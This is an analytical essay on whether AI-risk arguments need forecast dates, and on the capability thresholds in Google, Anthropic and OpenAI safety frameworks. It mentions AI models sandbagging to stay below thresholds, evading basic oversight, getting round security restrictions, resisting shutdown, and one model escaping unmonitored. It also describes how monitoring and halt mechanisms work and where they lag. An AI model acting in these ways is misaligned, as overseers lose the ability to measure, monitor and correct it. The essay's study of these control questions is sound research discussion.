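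The examples are one-sided, since researchers have also expected some inventions much too early, such as fusion power. They show that confident dates are unreliable, but they don't help much in judging whether AGI is near. Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, criticised the fire-alarm argument in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). Grace argued that people often act on serious risks without anything like an alarm, because evidence builds up and public discussion makes concern respectable. Something like this has since happened with AI, as governments and companies now have rules about loss of control.

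In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Bostrom and Russell because they are confident about the outcome, though not the date. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to predict where each molecule will go. Instead of giving a date, they propose an international ban on further development that starts now, because nobody knows how much time is left.

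Critics dispute the comparison's assumption that the outcome is easier to predict than the date, and they may be right. We know that ice melts and that chess programs win because both have happened many times, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Predictions about one have to rest on arguments about what training does to a system's goals, and the evidence on that is still thin and mixed.

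### What do we lose without a date?

One complaint about undated risks is that nobody can compare them with other problems. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move people to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. He added that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

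Russell's reply is a good reason for somebody to work on the problem, but it doesn't settle how much money a government should move from, for example, pandemic preparation to AI safety. That decision depends on how likely each disaster is in the years the budget can affect. Bostrom and Russell do offer rough answers. Bostrom thought superintelligence somewhat likely this century, and Russell has said it will probably arrive within his children's lifetime. An author can decline to name a year and still give a range, which is enough for many decisions.

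Another complaint is that an author who gives no date can never be shown wrong. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes too few predictions that anyone could test before the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem itself makes their theory hard to test in advance. Engineers can test a space probe on the ground, but they can't recall it if something fails after launch. Similarly, a system that could overpower its developers would differ in an important way from every weaker system they had tested. Once such a system existed, finding that a prediction had failed would be no use to anyone. That may be true, but it is a reason for people who hold the theory to look harder for predictions about weaker systems.

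A date would only partly answer this complaint. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 2030. If Caplan wins, we will know that it didn't happen by then, but not what a superintelligence would have done if someone had built one. To test claims about how a superintelligence would act, researchers need evidence about dispositions.

The strongest complaint is that researchers who refuse to think about dates can't tell which projects will finish in time. A ten-year project is no use if the danger arrives in three. The asteroid comparison doesn't answer this, because in Russell's example everyone knows when the asteroid will hit.

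### An illustration: a remedy that takes ten years

Suppose it would take ten years to develop a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power over humans. If researchers start at the beginning of 2027, they will have it at the end of 2036. If we knew dangerous systems would arrive at the end of 2029, there would be no point in starting. If we knew they would arrive at the end of 2040, the work could wait until the end of 2030.

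Forecasts aren't that certain, and this changes the answer. Treat 2029 and 2040 as medians, and assume that the chance of arrival is the same in every year that remains. If the median is m years away, the chance that dangerous systems have still not arrived after t years is

$$P(\text{not yet arrived})=2^{-t/m}.$$

The value of m is 3 for a median at the end of 2029 and 14 for a median at the end of 2040. The table gives the chance that a working remedy is ready before dangerous systems arrive. It includes a cruder remedy that takes only two years but has a 40 per cent chance of working.

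| Plan | Median 2029 | Median 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Start the ten-year remedy now | 10% | 61% |
| Start the ten-year remedy in five years | 3% | 48% |
| Start the two-year remedy now | 25% | 36% |
| Start the ten-year remedy now and pause AI development for five years | 31% | 78% |

Starting the ten-year remedy now is better than waiting under either median, so in this respect Russell is right that we don't need a date to begin. The advantage is larger under the later median (13 percentage points against 7) because a ten-year project probably wouldn't finish before an early arrival. If starting early were expensive, the later date could therefore justify the expense when the earlier one did not. A pause also helps under both medians, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that their policy doesn't depend on a forecast, although the table leaves out the downsides of a pause.

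The date does change the decision if there are only enough researchers for one remedy. They should choose the crude remedy if the median is 2029 and the thorough one if it is 2040. The two are equally good when the median is about six years away, near the end of 2032. So two people who expect 2035 and 2045 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose the ten-year project, but two who expect 2030 and 2035 should choose different remedies.

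### Rules that depend on ability

AI companies have mostly chosen a different substitute for dates, the capability threshold. A company specifies a level of ability in advance and commits to further precautions when a model reaches it. The commitment doesn't depend on when that happens, so people with very different timelines can agree on it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025). The version published the following April, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), replaces an exploratory section on misalignment with a level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". The level concerns instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out which steps would help achieve a goal. A model reaches it if it can discover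 and use enough about its own setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google calls this a "tracked" level, which is for risks that are significant but not severe. Its "critical" levels, for severe risks, include two about AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July and that Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that are moderately able to act independently and deceive people, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. A company could cross the threshold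 without improving its model, by relying on it more and giving it more access.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The main thresholds that bear on power-seeking are:

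| Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Stealth and Situational Awareness | Ability to understand its setting and get round basic oversight | Regular assessments of the remaining risk, including from internal use, and more safeguards if that risk is too high |
| Google: AI research, acceleration | Whether people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use, and stronger protection against theft |
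| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Independence, capacity for deception, access and reliance | A public account of the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | Ability to replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Logs of all critical development work, checks on the model's behaviour, and outside review of the risk report |
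| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, instead ties precautions to how the company is using a model. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet count on training alone to prevent harm. When employees begin to use a model for ordinary work, the model gains access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before each new stage, and the company can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

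### Does any threshold test for a disposition to seek power?

None of the thresholds in the table measures whether a system would seek power. Anthropic's explicitly covers what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", however it came to have the goal. Google's likewise concerns what a model could get away with.

Google considers a model's disposition after the model has reached its stealth level, and may find the risk acceptable if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. For the second claim, Anthropic draws on deliberately flawed training runs, direct tests of the models' behaviour, and its experience with earlier models.

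OpenAI comes closest to making disposition a condition, because a model must go through tests of how it tends to behave before employees can use it outside isolation. Some tests, as 日本時事新聞 explains, check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of real work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see what the new model would do. These tests are closer to the studies of shutdown and shortcuts than to a measure of ability. But a tendency to get round restrictions isn't always power-seeking, because a model may do it once to finish a task and gain nothing lasting.

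It makes sense to start with ability because a model that can't get past basic oversight can't do much damage, whatever its goals are. A company that knows its model can't do this doesn't have to solve the harder problem of identifying those goals. Ability also tends to rise from one generation to the next, while a disposition might appear or disappear with a change in training.

However, an ability test is accurate only if the model does its best. A model disposed to avoid restrictions could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, to stay below the threshold. The models most likely to do this are the ones the threshold is meant to identify. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A company therefore needs some evidence about a model's disposition before it can trust a low score.

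### Crossing a threshold before anyone notices

OpenAI's July incident shows how a rule based on ability can fail even if no model is hiding anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system reads signals inside the model as it produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed, which gives the company an incentive to set the capability threshold too high.

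Fast detection doesn't guarantee a fast response. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes in the September incident and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The 35-second halt that OpenAI has since introduced doesn't shorten the time people need to decide whether to use it.

Some companies define their thresholds in ways that make them hard to measure in time. Google's acceleration level applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so the company can confirm it only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its threshold, a doubling of progress. In July it revised the definition so that AI tools that only made up for a slowdown from other causes would not cross the threshold, and it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to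 operationalize". METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, but the range of its estimate extended from well below the threshold to well above it.

Anthropic may already have acted on one of its thresholds. A Swedish news report from November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relays a Financial Times story that the company had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised Anthropic at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself.

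Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger protections. In October 2024 the company turned this into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger protections, but would no longer automatically require them, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it had described did not call for them. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, just as a model was approaching the framework's highest level. Such changes may be improvements, since the early thresholds were guesses. But a company can quietly change its own threshold when a model gets close to it, which a forecaster can't do with a published date that is near.

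Outside reviewers worry about who checks the results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still largely depend on what Anthropic says about itself. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic no longer promises to follow its full recommendations alone, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

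OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. Companies would use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model had reached a threshold, but OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be. Perplexity also takes no account of reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable, or gain a new disposition, without any change in its perplexity.

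Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It describes these only for critical levels, which don't include the stealth level. How far below they should be depends on how much models will improve before the next test, so a company that uses thresholds to avoid predicting when a model will become dangerous still has to predict that improvement. Suppose a company defined a critical level as a certain time horizon and tested its models every six months. When time horizons doubled about every seven months, they grew by a factor of 1.8 between tests, so an alert at 55 per cent of the critical level would have been low enough. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2, and the alert would have to be at about 30 per cent.
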